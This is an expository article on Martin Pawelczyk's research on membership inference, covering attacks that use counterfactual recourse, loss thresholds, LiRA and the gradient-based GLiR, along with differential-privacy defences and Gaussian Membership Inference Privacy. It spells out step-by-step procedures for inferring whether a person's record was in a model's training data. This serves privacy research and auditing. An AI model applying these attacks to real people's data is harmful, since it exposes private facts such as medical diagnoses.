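# Martin Pawelczyk on membership inference, from algorithmic recourse to tests of unlearning

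## Membership inference and algorithmic recourse before 2022

Martin Pawelczyk is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at the University of Tübingen under Gjergji Kasneci and was then a postdoctoral scholar at Harvard with Himabindu Lakkaraju and Seth Neel. He has been a tenure-track professor in Vienna since February 2026, according to the University of Vienna's profile *Pawelczyk, Martin*. In three bodies of work, he has asked whether an outsider can use what a trained model gives out to tell if a particular person's record was in the training data. He first asked this about explanations of automated decisions, then based a definition of privacy on the question, and later used it to check whether the influence of data had really been removed from a model.

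The work draws on two older lines of research, algorithmic recourse and membership inference, which had developed largely apart.

### Recourse

Suppose a bank trains a classifier f that turns an applicant's record x (income, debts, years in a job) into a score between 0 and 1, and gives loans only to applicants who score above a threshold, say 0.5. Algorithmic recourse is advice to a refused applicant on what to change to get a favourable decision. It usually comes as a counterfactual explanation, which is a second record, x′ = x + δ, close to the first, that the classifier would approve. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who is refused at an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000, so δ is £15,000 of extra income with nothing else changed. This gives the applicant something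 to act on without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

Finding x′ is a search with two aims that pull against each other. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, write it as

minimise, over x′ in A: ℓ(f(x′), 1) + λ · c(x, x′)

The first term is a loss, which shrinks as the classifier's output for x′ approaches 1 (approval). The second is the cost of moving from x to x′, in practice usually a distance. λ weights the cost against the loss, so a large λ keeps the suggestion close to the applicant's current circumstances but may leave it short of approval. A is the set of changes a person could actually make, which rules out advice to change sex or grow younger. Wachter and colleagues instead multiply the loss by λ and raise it gradually until the search gets close enough to the desired output, so in their notation a large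 λ favours approval.

The choice of distance affects which counterfactual a search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, took a student predicted to do slightly better than average, and searched for the nearest record with an exactly average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search cut the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the entrance exam score. When they switched to absolute differences, each divided by how much that feature typically varies across the data, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell from 39 to 34. The student and the model were the same both times, so the counterfactual distance c(x, x′), which Pawelczyk's 2022 attack uses, depends on the recourse algorithm as well as on the model.

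In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019) introduced C-CHVAE (also written CCHVAE), a counterfactual method that searches within a neural network's compressed representation of the data so that its suggestions resemble real records. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) released *CARLA*, a software library that benchmarks 11 counterfactual methods.

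### The membership game

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Researchers define it as a game between a model owner and an attacker. The owner draws a training set from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. On heads the owner picks a record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record, can query the model, and guesses how the coin fell. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, score the attacker by "advantage", the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members). Blind guessing scores 0, and a perfect attacker scores practically 1.

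Overfitting gives the attacker a chance. Training reduces the model's errors on the records it sees, but may not reduce its errors on other people's records as much. Yeom and colleagues derived the exact relationship for a simple attacker who answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the model's loss on the record. That attacker's advantage equals the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by the largest possible loss. For a classifier scored as right or wrong, the advantage is the gap in accuracy between training records and new ones. If a model gets every training record right and three quarters of new ones, the attacker's advantage is 0.25.

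Overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also constructed a training algorithm that plants secret query-and-answer pairs in the model, one set for each training record. Someone who holds the secret key can tell almost perfectly whether a record was in the training data, although the model generalises nearly as well as one trained normally. The attack requires a malicious developer, but it shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not prove privacy.

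Membership inference is a privacy problem even though the attacker must already hold the record, and Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*. First, membership can itself be the secret. The first such attack, on genetic data in 2008, concerned medical studies in which belonging to the case group meant having a rare condition. Similarly, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with one disease, anyone who can place a neighbour's record in the training set learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Second, membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so a model that is vulnerable to it may have worse leaks, up to the extraction of whole training records. Hospitals are also exposed because models trained on small patient cohorts often memorise heavily, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous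 Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out.

### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest widely used attack, also due to Yeom and colleagues, computes the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. The attacker needs little more than the record's true label and the loss function.

For years researchers judged membership inference attacks by average accuracy, which can be badly misleading. Suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 members of the training data and 1,000 non-members. The first is 51% accurate and flags 510 members and 490 non-members, so its flags are barely more reliable than a coin flip. The second flags only 50 members and 10 non-members. Its accuracy is just 52%, but five out of six of its flags are correct, so it exposes 50 people's membership with fair certainty. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive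 rate distinguishes the two attacks. For the second attack, it is 5% at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) made this case against the whole earlier literature. The researchers trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and ran the loss-threshold attack on it. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it is most confident of membership. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. It was good at spotting non-members, because a picture with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training set. A low loss is weak evidence of membership, because the model gets easy pictures right whether or not it has trained on them.

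Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, corrects for this by judging each record against its own history. It works as follows.

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many shadow models on random subsets, so that half of them train on the record in question and half do not. The idea of shadow models comes from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the first such attack on machine learning models.
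2. The attacker notes each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and rescales it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits two normal distributions, one to the models that saw the record and one to those that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target model, rescales its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A ratio above a chosen threshold means "member".

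Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rescaled confidence averages 6 in models trained on the record and 3 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model returns 5.5, the likelihood ratio is e³, so the observation is about 20 times more probable if the record was in the training set. For a record that is easier to predict, the two averages might be 6 and 5.9. The same 5.5 would give the attacker almost no information about membership, and LiRA would rightly not infer that the record was in the training set.

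This is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. When both hypotheses are fully specified, no other test identifies more members at the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal because it reduces the whole model to one number and estimates the two curves from a limited set of shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, where the loss threshold identified none, and 27.6% on the harder CIFAR-100. With 25,000 members and as many non-members, the CIFAR-10 result means that LiRA identified 2,100 members while mislabeling 25 non-members. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, only about four points better than the loss threshold's.

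LiRA requires a lot of computation because it uses many shadow models, 256 in most of these experiments, and needs new ones for each new batch of records. Carlini and colleagues therefore offer an offline version, which fits only the "did not see the record" curve, using models trained in advance. It flags a record when the target model's confidence is improbably high for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online version's. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still reports that most researchers regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false positive rates among those that use only a model's outputs.

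### Differential privacy

An attack can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack cannot show that it does not, since a cleverer attacker may come along. Differential privacy is the standard way to get a guarantee. A training algorithm M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and for every set Y of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ Y]

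With ε = 0.1, swapping one person's record for another's can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105. The definition covers every possible dataset, including those nobody would ever collect, and it holds against an attacker who knows all the records but one and has unlimited computing power. Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership attacker's advantage against an algorithm that satisfies the definition can exceed e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but above roughly ε = 0.7 it exceeds 1, the largest advantage any attacker could have, and is no longer informative.

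Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy, because the algorithm has to blur each person's influence with random noise. For some tasks, better engineering cannot remove all of this loss. Gaucher and colleagues consider the simple task of publishing the average of n records, each with d independent measurements of unit variance. A differentially private algorithm can do this with an error of about √d/n per measurement. When d is larger than n, any algorithm that is much more accurate is open to an attack that, with high probability, correctly names at least one member while keeping its false positive rate at or below 1/(2n). With 1,000 people and 10,000 measurements each, and ignoring constant factors, the private error is about 0.1, compared with about 0.03 for the ordinary average. Pawelczyk's 2023 privacy definition is based on the hope that protecting against an attacker who knows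 less might sacrifice less accuracy.

### What explanations were known to leak

Nearly all of this work concerned models that return predictions. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to examine at length whether explanations also leak training data. They studied feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Their attack computes the variance of these numbers across a record's features and labels the record a member of the training set when the variance is low. The rationale is that training tends to push the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer flips, away from the training records. Far from the boundary, small changes to a record barely change the output, so the attributions are all small and vary little.

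The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on two low-dimensional datasets, the Adult census data and a set of diabetic patients. The models trained on those two had hardly overfitted (the Adult model was 85% accurate on both training and test data), so there was little for the attack to detect. It also failed on images, because attributions vary so much between images that they obscure the membership signal. In synthetic data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between attributions and membership up to about 100 features and a clear one between 1,000 and 10,000. They found no evidence that an explanation helps an attacker who can already see the loss. The added risk is therefore to services that give a decision and an explanation but withhold the model's confidence.

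A bank offering recourse is such a service, and by 2020 there was evidence that counterfactuals reveal a good deal about a model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used them to copy a model. Each query returns the model's decision on a record and a nearby record on the other side of the decision boundary, so a few hundred queries trace the boundary closely. With 250 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 90% of test records across three datasets. With 1,000, it agreed on roughly 94% for Adult, 93% for the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and 98% for a credit-default dataset. An ordinary copying attack on Adult, using 8,059 queries and no counterfactuals, reached 81% agreement.

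That attack steals the bank's model but does not directly reveal whose records trained it. Shokri and colleagues had inferred membership in the training data, but from attributions. Nobody had tested whether a counterfactual reveals if the person it is meant to help was in the training data. Existing membership attacks were also hard to apply to recourse, because the loss threshold and LiRA both need the model's confidence and the record's true label, and a refused applicant receives neither. Aïvodji and colleagues needed hundreds of queries, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that a real applicant would typically get a single recourse. An attacker in that position has two records, x and x′, and the distance between them.

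## The 2022 attack on algorithmic recourse and the defences that followed

Pawelczyk and colleagues assume an attacker who sees a refused applicant's record and the one recourse the applicant received, but not the model's confidence or the record's true label. The attacker also knows how the bank trains its model and generates recourse, and can draw other records from the same population. Since only refused applicants get recourse, the owner in this version of the membership game picks either a refused member of the training set or a refused outsider.

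Pawelczyk and colleagues present this as the first membership attack to use recourse, though an earlier attack was a partial precedent. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactuals to train shadow models, then inferred membership from differences between those models' predictions and the target's. The 2022 attacks need only the distance between x and x′, not the target's predictions.

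### Two attacks on one distance

If training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, as Shokri and colleagues had argued, a refused applicant whose record was in the training data should need a larger change to be approved than one whose record was not. The simpler attack therefore labels a record a member of the training set if the size of this change, the counterfactual distance c(x, x′), is at or above a threshold. This distance equals the distance to the boundary if the recourse algorithm finds the nearest record that would be approved, but it is only a rough proxy if the algorithm looks for realistic changes.

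A single threshold applies the same cutoff to all applicants, although some are far from approval under any model. Like LiRA, the second attack corrects for this by comparing each applicant's distance with the distances they would have under models trained without their record.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on data that does not include the record.
2. The attacker generates a recourse for the record from each shadow model and takes the logarithm of each distance.
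3. The attacker computes the mean and standard deviation of these logarithms, on the assumption that they follow a normal distribution (so that the distances themselves are "log-normal").
4. The attacker chooses a false positive rate, say 1%, and flags the record as a member if its real distance exceeds the point that only 1% of non-member distances should exceed.

Suppose the logarithms have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so a typical distance is 1. The 99th percentile of a standard normal distribution is about 2.33, so the cut-off is e^(2.33 × 0.5), or about 3.2. The attacker flags an applicant whose recourse has length 3.5 but not one whose recourse has length 2.5. An attacker willing to accept 10% false positives would lower the cut-off to 1.9 and flag both.

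Like the offline version of LiRA, the test is one-sided: it models only non-members, so the same shadow models serve for everyone.

The algorithm printed in both the preprint and the published version of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper swaps its two outputs, returning "non-member" for a large distance. The equation for the threshold attack and the discussion of the results show that a large distance should mean "member". Two later papers copied the error, and it matters to anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper rather than from Pawelczyk's online code.

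### Results on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the attacks on the Adult census data, on home-equity credit applications (Heloc, 23 features) and on the records of diabetic hospital patients (42 features). For each dataset they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 nodes on 5,000 records, and gave the attacker another 5,000 for training shadow models. They generated recourse with three algorithms. SCFE is the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, GS samples at random in a growing region around the applicant, and CCHVAE is Pawelczyk's own method from 2019. CCHVAE found no recourse for the diabetes data, which left eight combinations of dataset and algorithm.

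The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for the ratio attack, the probability that the attack rates a random member as more likely to be a member than a random outsider. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last two columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing gives 1%.

| Data | Recourse | AUC, ratio attack | Threshold attack at 1% | Ratio attack at 1% |
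|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SCFE | 0.499 | 1.21% | 1.58% |
| Adult | GS | 0.510 | 0.97% | 0.95% |
| Adult | CCHVAE | 0.507 | 1.57% | 1.34% |
| Heloc | SCFE | 0.583 | 1.55% | 1.35% |
| Heloc | GS | 0.503 | 1.76% | 3.72% |
| Heloc | CCHVAE | 0.679 | 0.16% | 5.13% |
| Diabetes | SCFE | 0.505 | 0.93% | 1.13% |
| Diabetes | GS | 0.505 | 0.83% | 1.59% |

The paper concludes that recourses from a wide range of methods show "significant privacy leakage". This is a fair description of the Heloc result. If members and non-members are equally common, a true positive rate of 5.13% at a 1% false positive rate means that about 84% of the people the attacker flags are members. With a true positive rate of 1.35%, the figure is 57%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

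Elsewhere the evidence is weak. Pawelczyk and colleagues give no error bars, but by a rough calculation, even with 5,000 members and 5,000 outsiders, the measured rate for a useless attack would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The real error was larger, because only refused applicants count and the groups were therefore smaller. The excess over guessing is 0.13 points for Diabetes with SCFE, 0.34 for Adult with CCHVAE and 0.35 for Heloc with SCFE, all of which could be noise. The two excesses of almost 0.6 points are borderline. Only the Heloc results for GS and CCHVAE are clearly beyond chance at this false positive rate. The AUC of 0.583 shows that SCFE also leaks some membership information on Heloc, though not in the cases where the attacker is most confident.

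Overfitting does not fully explain why Heloc stands out. The Heloc network was right on 100% of its training records and 67% of new ones, a gap of 33 points. The diabetes network had a larger gap of 38 points (91% against 53%), yet the attack on it was close to guessing. By the formula of Yeom and colleagues, an attacker who knew the true labels and called every correctly classified record a member would have an advantage of roughly 0.38 on the diabetes data. The diabetes network had clearly memorised a good deal, but the best ratio attack, which used the length of a recourse, had an advantage of only about 0.03.

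### The reversed test

The strongest result in the table, 5.13%, is for CCHVAE, where Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the test and flagged a record as a member when its distance was unusually short. Their explanation is that CCHVAE generates its suggestions with a model that has also learned from the data, and such models tend to produce outputs closer to training records than to other records. A member's recourse therefore tends to be close to its record, which can outweigh the effect of the boundary having moved away.

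That is plausible, but the explanation came after the result. An attacker who had decided beforehand that "long means member" would have done worse than guessing on Heloc, since reversing the direction turns an AUC of 0.679 into 0.321. Choosing the better direction afterwards also makes weak results look stronger, because even with pure noise, one of the two directions will usually look slightly better than chance. This makes the 1.34% for Adult with CCHVAE even less convincing.

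A capable attacker who knows the recourse algorithm and has data could get round the problem by training a few models. They could then generate recourses for records known to be in or out of each model's training set and see which group gets the longer ones. The reported figure for CCHVAE is therefore best read as what an attacker could achieve after this extra step.

### Dimension and model size

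To find out what makes recourse leak, Pawelczyk and colleagues used synthetic data, with SCFE as the recourse method. They first trained logistic regressions on 5,000 records with between 100 and 7,000 features. The nearest counterfactual for a linear model has an exact formula, so a poor search could not distort the distances. With 100 features, members and non-members had nearly the same distances, and the model was about equally accurate on both (95.7% and 95.1%). With 7,000 features, the distances differed, and accuracy was 97.6% on members and 87.2% on non-members.

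The ratio attack improved as the number of features grew, and it outperformed both the loss threshold and the offline version of LiRA, although those attacks use the true label and the loss. But once there were as many features as training records, the simple thresholds on loss and on distance began to outperform both ratio tests.

With neural networks, the researchers could vary size and dimension separately. A larger network did not improve the attack at 50 features but improved it a great deal at 150. Against the largest 150-feature network, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 nodes, the ratio attack did considerably better than LiRA. All these networks fitted their training data perfectly, and those with 150 features were more accurate on new records (about 91% to 92%, against 86% to 88%). The attack therefore worked better where the accuracy gap was smaller, which again suggests that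 the gap is a poor measure of how much recourse reveals.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two reasons for the weaker results on the real datasets. These datasets all had fewer than 50 features, and SCFE may fail to find the nearest counterfactual for a neural network. Many lending models also use few features, so the synthetic results point to a risk for datasets with many features more than for an ordinary loan application.

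### What differential privacy would guarantee

The paper also asks whether such leakage is inevitable, and proves that it is not. If the whole procedure that produces recourse satisfies ε-differential privacy with respect to the training data, then every attacker's balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) obeys

BA ≤ 1/2 + (1 − e^−ε)/2

The proof starts from the guarantee of differential privacy that any given recourse is at most e^ε times as probable when the record was in the training data as when it was not. The same limit applies to the probability that the attacker says "member", so the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate. The bound follows from substituting this inequality into the definition of balanced accuracy and noting that the true positive rate cannot exceed 1.

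The bound is 0.548 for ε = 0.1 and 0.816 for ε = 1, which seems weak. The intermediate step is more useful at low false positive rates. If the attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members, the true positive rate can be at most 1.1% for ε = 0.1 and 2.7% for ε = 1. Even ε = 1 would have ruled out both strong Heloc results.

Pawelczyk and colleagues nonetheless say that differential privacy is no "silver bullet". Private training reduces accuracy even on fairly simple benchmarks. It can also shift the decision boundary relative to the people who need recourse, so that the advice they get requires larger changes or is harder to act on.

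### Private recourse and its costs

Both drawbacks appeared when Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023) built private recourse methods in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*. They worked at Harvard with Lakkaraju and thanked Pawelczyk for his guidance. Their first method trains a logistic regression with differential privacy and computes recourse from it as usual. On Heloc, accuracy on new records fell from 85% to 56% at ε = 1 and to 53% at ε = 0.5. On images of handwritten digits, it fell from 94% to about 50% and 48% at the same settings. The attacks' success dropped to roughly chance, but the models had learned so little that there was little information to leak.

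Their second method, Laplace Recourse, adds random noise of scale 1/ε to the applicant's predicted probability, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and computes the recourse from the noisy value. The model is unchanged and keeps its accuracy, but the noise distorts the applicant's recourse. At ε = 1, the noise is as large as the whole range of possible probabilities. An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.3 has a 37% chance of ending up at exactly 0, where the formula gives an infinitely long recourse, and a 25% chance of ending up at 1, which counts as already approved. Huang and colleagues found that the distances approached the original ones as they raised ε through 5, 10 and 20. At ε = 5, the bound on balanced accuracy is already 0.997.

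The privacy proof for Laplace Recourse also appears to have a gap. It relies on the rule that anything computed from a private output stays private, provided the computation does not use the training data again. But the method's last step uses the model's weights, which were learned from that data without added noise, so the proof covers only the noisy probability, not the recourse the applicant receives.

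As evidence on the 2022 attack, these experiments narrow its reach. On Adult the attacks were near chance with no defence at all, so Huang and colleagues moved that dataset to an appendix. On synthetic data with at least as many features as training records, attacks remained hard to prevent even with the defences on, in line with the earlier finding about dimension. (Their appendix repeats the swapped outputs.)

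In *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse*, Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied recourse that lays out a path of several steps, which is more exposed to privacy leaks. An existing method, FACE, builds these paths from real training records, so it reveals one customer's data to another. Their replacement, PrivRecourse, clusters the training data with a differentially private algorithm, links the cluster centres into a network and finds the shortest path to an approved centre. The classifier is also differentially private, and the total privacy budget is the sum of the two.

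Privacy makes PrivRecourse's advice somewhat worse. On Adult, the average step grew from 0.07 to 0.17 on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the number of unnecessary changes in the final suggestion rose from 0.43 to 1.45. On Heloc, the step grew from 0.12 to 0.18. In one example, a 41-year-old reaches a favourable outcome at age 48 with shorter working hours under FACE's suggestion, and the same outcome at 52 under PrivRecourse's. However, the private suggestions lie deeper among approved records and are less likely to fail after a small change.

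Pentyala and colleagues did not run a membership attack and relied on the formal privacy guarantee. Their total privacy budgets were ε = 2 for Adult and ε = 4 for Heloc. At a 1% false positive rate, ε = 4 allows a true positive rate of up to 55%, ten times what the 2022 attack achieved on Heloc without any protection. Real leakage may be far below that ceiling, but one cannot tell from the guarantee alone.

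Another 2023 proposal, *Simple Steps to Success*, adds Gaussian noise to the direction in which an applicant should move. Each direction offered uses more of the privacy budget, so five directions at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 2.5. Giving applicants a choice is otherwise good practice, but here it weakens the privacy guarantee.

### Later measurements

Later attacks combine counterfactuals with other information. *Explanations Leak* (2026) reports that counterfactuals make shadow-model attacks on commercial prediction services highly effective, and that exposing them can substantially weaken the protection differential privacy gives. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues in which adding counterfactuals to such an attack raised its success on EEG data from about 58% to 77%. These results support the claim that recourse can leak membership, but they do not test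 whether a single distance is enough for an attack. *XposedMIA* also extends the idea to image classifiers, with an attack that uses visual counterfactuals and no shadow models.

In June 2026, Babaei, Wang and colleagues published the most direct check on the 2022 attack, *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. They ran the ratio attack on four datasets with four counterfactual methods and averaged the results over five runs. On Adult, Heloc and a newer census dataset, the attack's AUC stayed between 0.47 and 0.51. The attack worked only on the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, the smallest of the four, and only with two of the methods (AUCs of 0.65 and 0.57). On Heloc with SCFE, its AUC was 0.472, compared with 0.583 in 2022.

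These scores may be inverted, because their description of the attack has the same swapped outputs. If their code does too, 0.472 should be 0.528, but the 0.65 on COMPAS should then be 0.35. Either way, the signal is weak on three of the four datasets, and no single direction works on all four.

Babaei and colleagues' own attack assumes an attacker who cannot query the model but has collected many other people's counterfactuals and 500 reference records from the population. The attacker treats the counterfactuals as if they were synthetic data made to resemble the training set, and pools several existing attacks on such data. Most of these check whether the counterfactuals are unusually close to the target's record. The pooled attack had a higher AUC than the ratio attack in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a best score of 0.69 on COMPAS. Outside COMPAS, its AUC never exceeded 0.534, even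 against a method that returns real training records as its counterfactuals. It also needs 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals on the small datasets and 5,000 to 10,000 on the large ones.

These measurements mostly revise the 2022 finding. Counterfactuals do leak membership, but the amount depends heavily on the dataset and the recourse method, and the length of a single recourse is usually a poor signal. Limiting each customer to one recourse does not make a bank safe, since customers can pool the recourses they receive. Babaei and colleagues did not retest CCHVAE or GS, so the two strongest results of 2022 still rest on one network trained on one dataset.

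## Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy, 2023

In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), Tobias Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci proposed a weaker privacy guarantee than differential privacy to reduce the loss of accuracy. Leemann and Pawelczyk contributed equally.

Leemann and colleagues object to the attacker that differential privacy assumes. That attacker may choose the whole dataset, so an algorithm must hide even the difference between an empty dataset and one that contains only the number 1,000,000. In membership inference, the data are drawn from a population, and the attacker can neither plant records nor see the rest of the data, as in a hospital where only trusted staff can edit the records. Carlini and colleagues had also found that models with ε above 5,000, which is formally almost no privacy, still resist membership attacks to some extent. Leemann and colleagues wanted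 a definition under which this resistance would count as privacy.

### Trade-off functions and f-MIP

The main tool, the trade-off function, comes from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su. For each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate (the share of members missed) that any test can reach. If the output reveals nothing, the attacker can only guess, and the function is 1 − α. The further the curve falls below that line, the more the algorithm leaks. An algorithm satisfies f-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, the trade-off function never falls below a chosen curve f.

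A definition based on the membership game needs one more step, because the attacker's test changes with the target. For a target x′, the attacker uses the output to test whether the training set was n random records or x′ plus n − 1 random records. This may be easy for an unusual record and almost impossible for a typical one. An attacker limited to an overall false positive rate of 1% might therefore accept 5% on the easy records and almost none on the rest. For each overall false positive rate, Leemann and colleagues take the lowest average false negative rate that any division of the false positives among targets can achieve. An algorithm satisfies f-Membership Inference Privacy (f-MIP) if the resulting curve never falls below f.

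Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy (GMIP) is the special case in which f is

g_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the trade-off for deciding whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. Differential privacy has a Gaussian version with the same curve, and Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, work out what each μ allows. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible attack catches 3.4% of members if μ = 0.5, 9.2% if μ = 1 and 37% if μ = 2.

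Any algorithm that satisfies f-differential privacy also satisfies f-MIP with the same f, because the differential privacy guarantee holds for every dataset and target, and an attacker who does not know the dataset can do no better than one who does. The converse fails, for example, when a server publishes the plain average of 500 numbers. Someone who knows 499 of them can work out the last one exactly, so the average has no useful differential privacy, but a membership attacker who knows none of them may learn very little. f-MIP also does not cover planted records or extreme outliers from outside the population, and Leemann and colleagues recommend it only where the data owner can rule out tampering.

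### What one averaged gradient reveals

Most large models learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of n records and computes a gradient for each, a list of d numbers measuring how a small change in each of the model's d parameters would change the model's loss on that record. It then averages the gradients and uses the average to adjust the parameters. The training data affects the model only through these averages, so Leemann and colleagues ask what one average reveals about the training data.

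Let ḡ be the mean gradient in the population, Σ the covariance matrix (which describes how gradients vary), and θ′ the target's gradient. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large batch is nearly normal:

- without the target, it has mean ḡ and covariance Σ/n;
- with the target, it has mean ḡ + (θ′ − ḡ)/n and covariance (n − 1)Σ/n².

One member thus moves the expected average by 1/n of its own distance from the population mean. It also narrows the spread slightly, because one of the n gradients is no longer random. Since both mean and spread change, the likelihood ratio depends on a squared distance, the one between the published average and θ′, measured in units that allow for Σ. Suitably scaled, this squared distance follows a non-central chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold for any false positive rate. When d and n are large, the resulting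 trade-off is close to g_μ with

μ_step = (d + (2n − 1)K) / (n · √(2d + 4nK))

K, the "gradient susceptibility", measures how unusual the target's gradient is. It is the squared distance between θ′ and ḡ, again scaled to account for Σ. For large n, the formula is close to √(K/n), which is the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation of the average. Larger batches therefore improve privacy, while more parameters reduce it because a typical record has K close to d.

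Noisy training clips each gradient to a maximum length C and then adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to every coordinate of the average. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing the batch size from n to n + τ²n²/C².

With K = d and no noise, the formula simplifies to μ_step = √(2d/(2n + 1)). For 650 parameters and a batch of 500, μ_step is 1.14, and the best attack identifies about 12% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Gaucher and colleagues use a simpler test for averages of uncorrelated normal data. They multiply the published average's deviation from the population mean by the target's deviation, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. For an ordinary average, the typical gap between members and non-members is about √(d/n) standard deviations, the same scale as μ_step.

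### A whole training run

For a run of T steps on N records, Leemann and colleagues adapt a result of Dong, Roth and Su:

μ = √2 · c · √( exp(μ_step²) · Φ(1.5 μ_step) + 3Φ(−0.5 μ_step) − 2 ), where c = n√T/N

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they took a network already trained on other images and retrained only its last layer, which has 650 parameters. They used 48,000 images in batches of 400 for 10 epochs (passes through the data), or 1,200 steps. This gives c = 0.289 and μ_step = 1.27, so μ is about 0.79 for the whole run with no noise. This is lower than μ_step because each image is in only one of every 120 batches and the attacker does not know which. At a 1% false positive rate, the best attack would identify about 6% of members.

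This result depends on the small last layer. With ten times as many parameters and everything else unchanged, μ_step rises to 4.0 and the formula gives a μ of about 1,365, which offers no protection. Ordinary training can have a meaningful GMIP guarantee without added noise, but only if the number of trainable parameters is not much larger than the batch size.

The formula behind the 0.79 figure also assumes that the averages at different steps are independent, which is not true in real training. Differentially private training adds fresh noise that protects each step regardless of what earlier steps revealed. Without noise, the attacker's uncertainty comes only from the other records, and training uses the same records in every epoch. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that successive steps are not independent and leave a better model of the dependence to future work.

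### The GLiR attack

The derivation also yields an attack, the Gradient Likelihood Ratio attack (GLiR). Unlike LiRA and the 2022 ratio attack, it needs no shadow models, because a formula describes how non-members look. At each training step:

1. The attacker draws background records from the population and computes their gradients at the model's current parameters.
2. From these, the attacker estimates the mean gradient and the covariance.
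3. The attacker computes the target's gradient and its K.
4. The attacker measures the squared distance between the published average and the target's gradient, allowing for the covariance, and multiplies it by n.
5. The attacker finds the probability that a non-member would score this low or lower, using the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and non-centrality nK. This is the p-value.

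The attacker adds up the logarithms of the p-values from several steps and calls the record a member if the total is below a threshold.

The attack algorithm printed in the paper contains two slips. Its last step uses the inverse of the distribution function, but a p-value is computed with the function itself. It also multiplies the distance by n − 1, but the paper's derivation gives n.

GLiR needs much more access than the 2022 attack. The attacker must see the average gradient of each batch. This is realistic in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of data, but a refused loan applicant never sees a gradient. GLiR also needs the target's true label, since the gradient of the loss depends on it, although the paper's comparison of attacks lists the label as unnecessary.

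Leemann and colleagues used GLiR to audit their theory. They chose batch sizes so that the predicted μ_step was about 1.14 on CIFAR-10, Adult and Purchase, a set of shopping records. On simulated gradients with a known mean and covariance, the attack matched the predicted curve. On gradients from real models it did worse, because the attacker had to estimate the mean and covariance from a sample.

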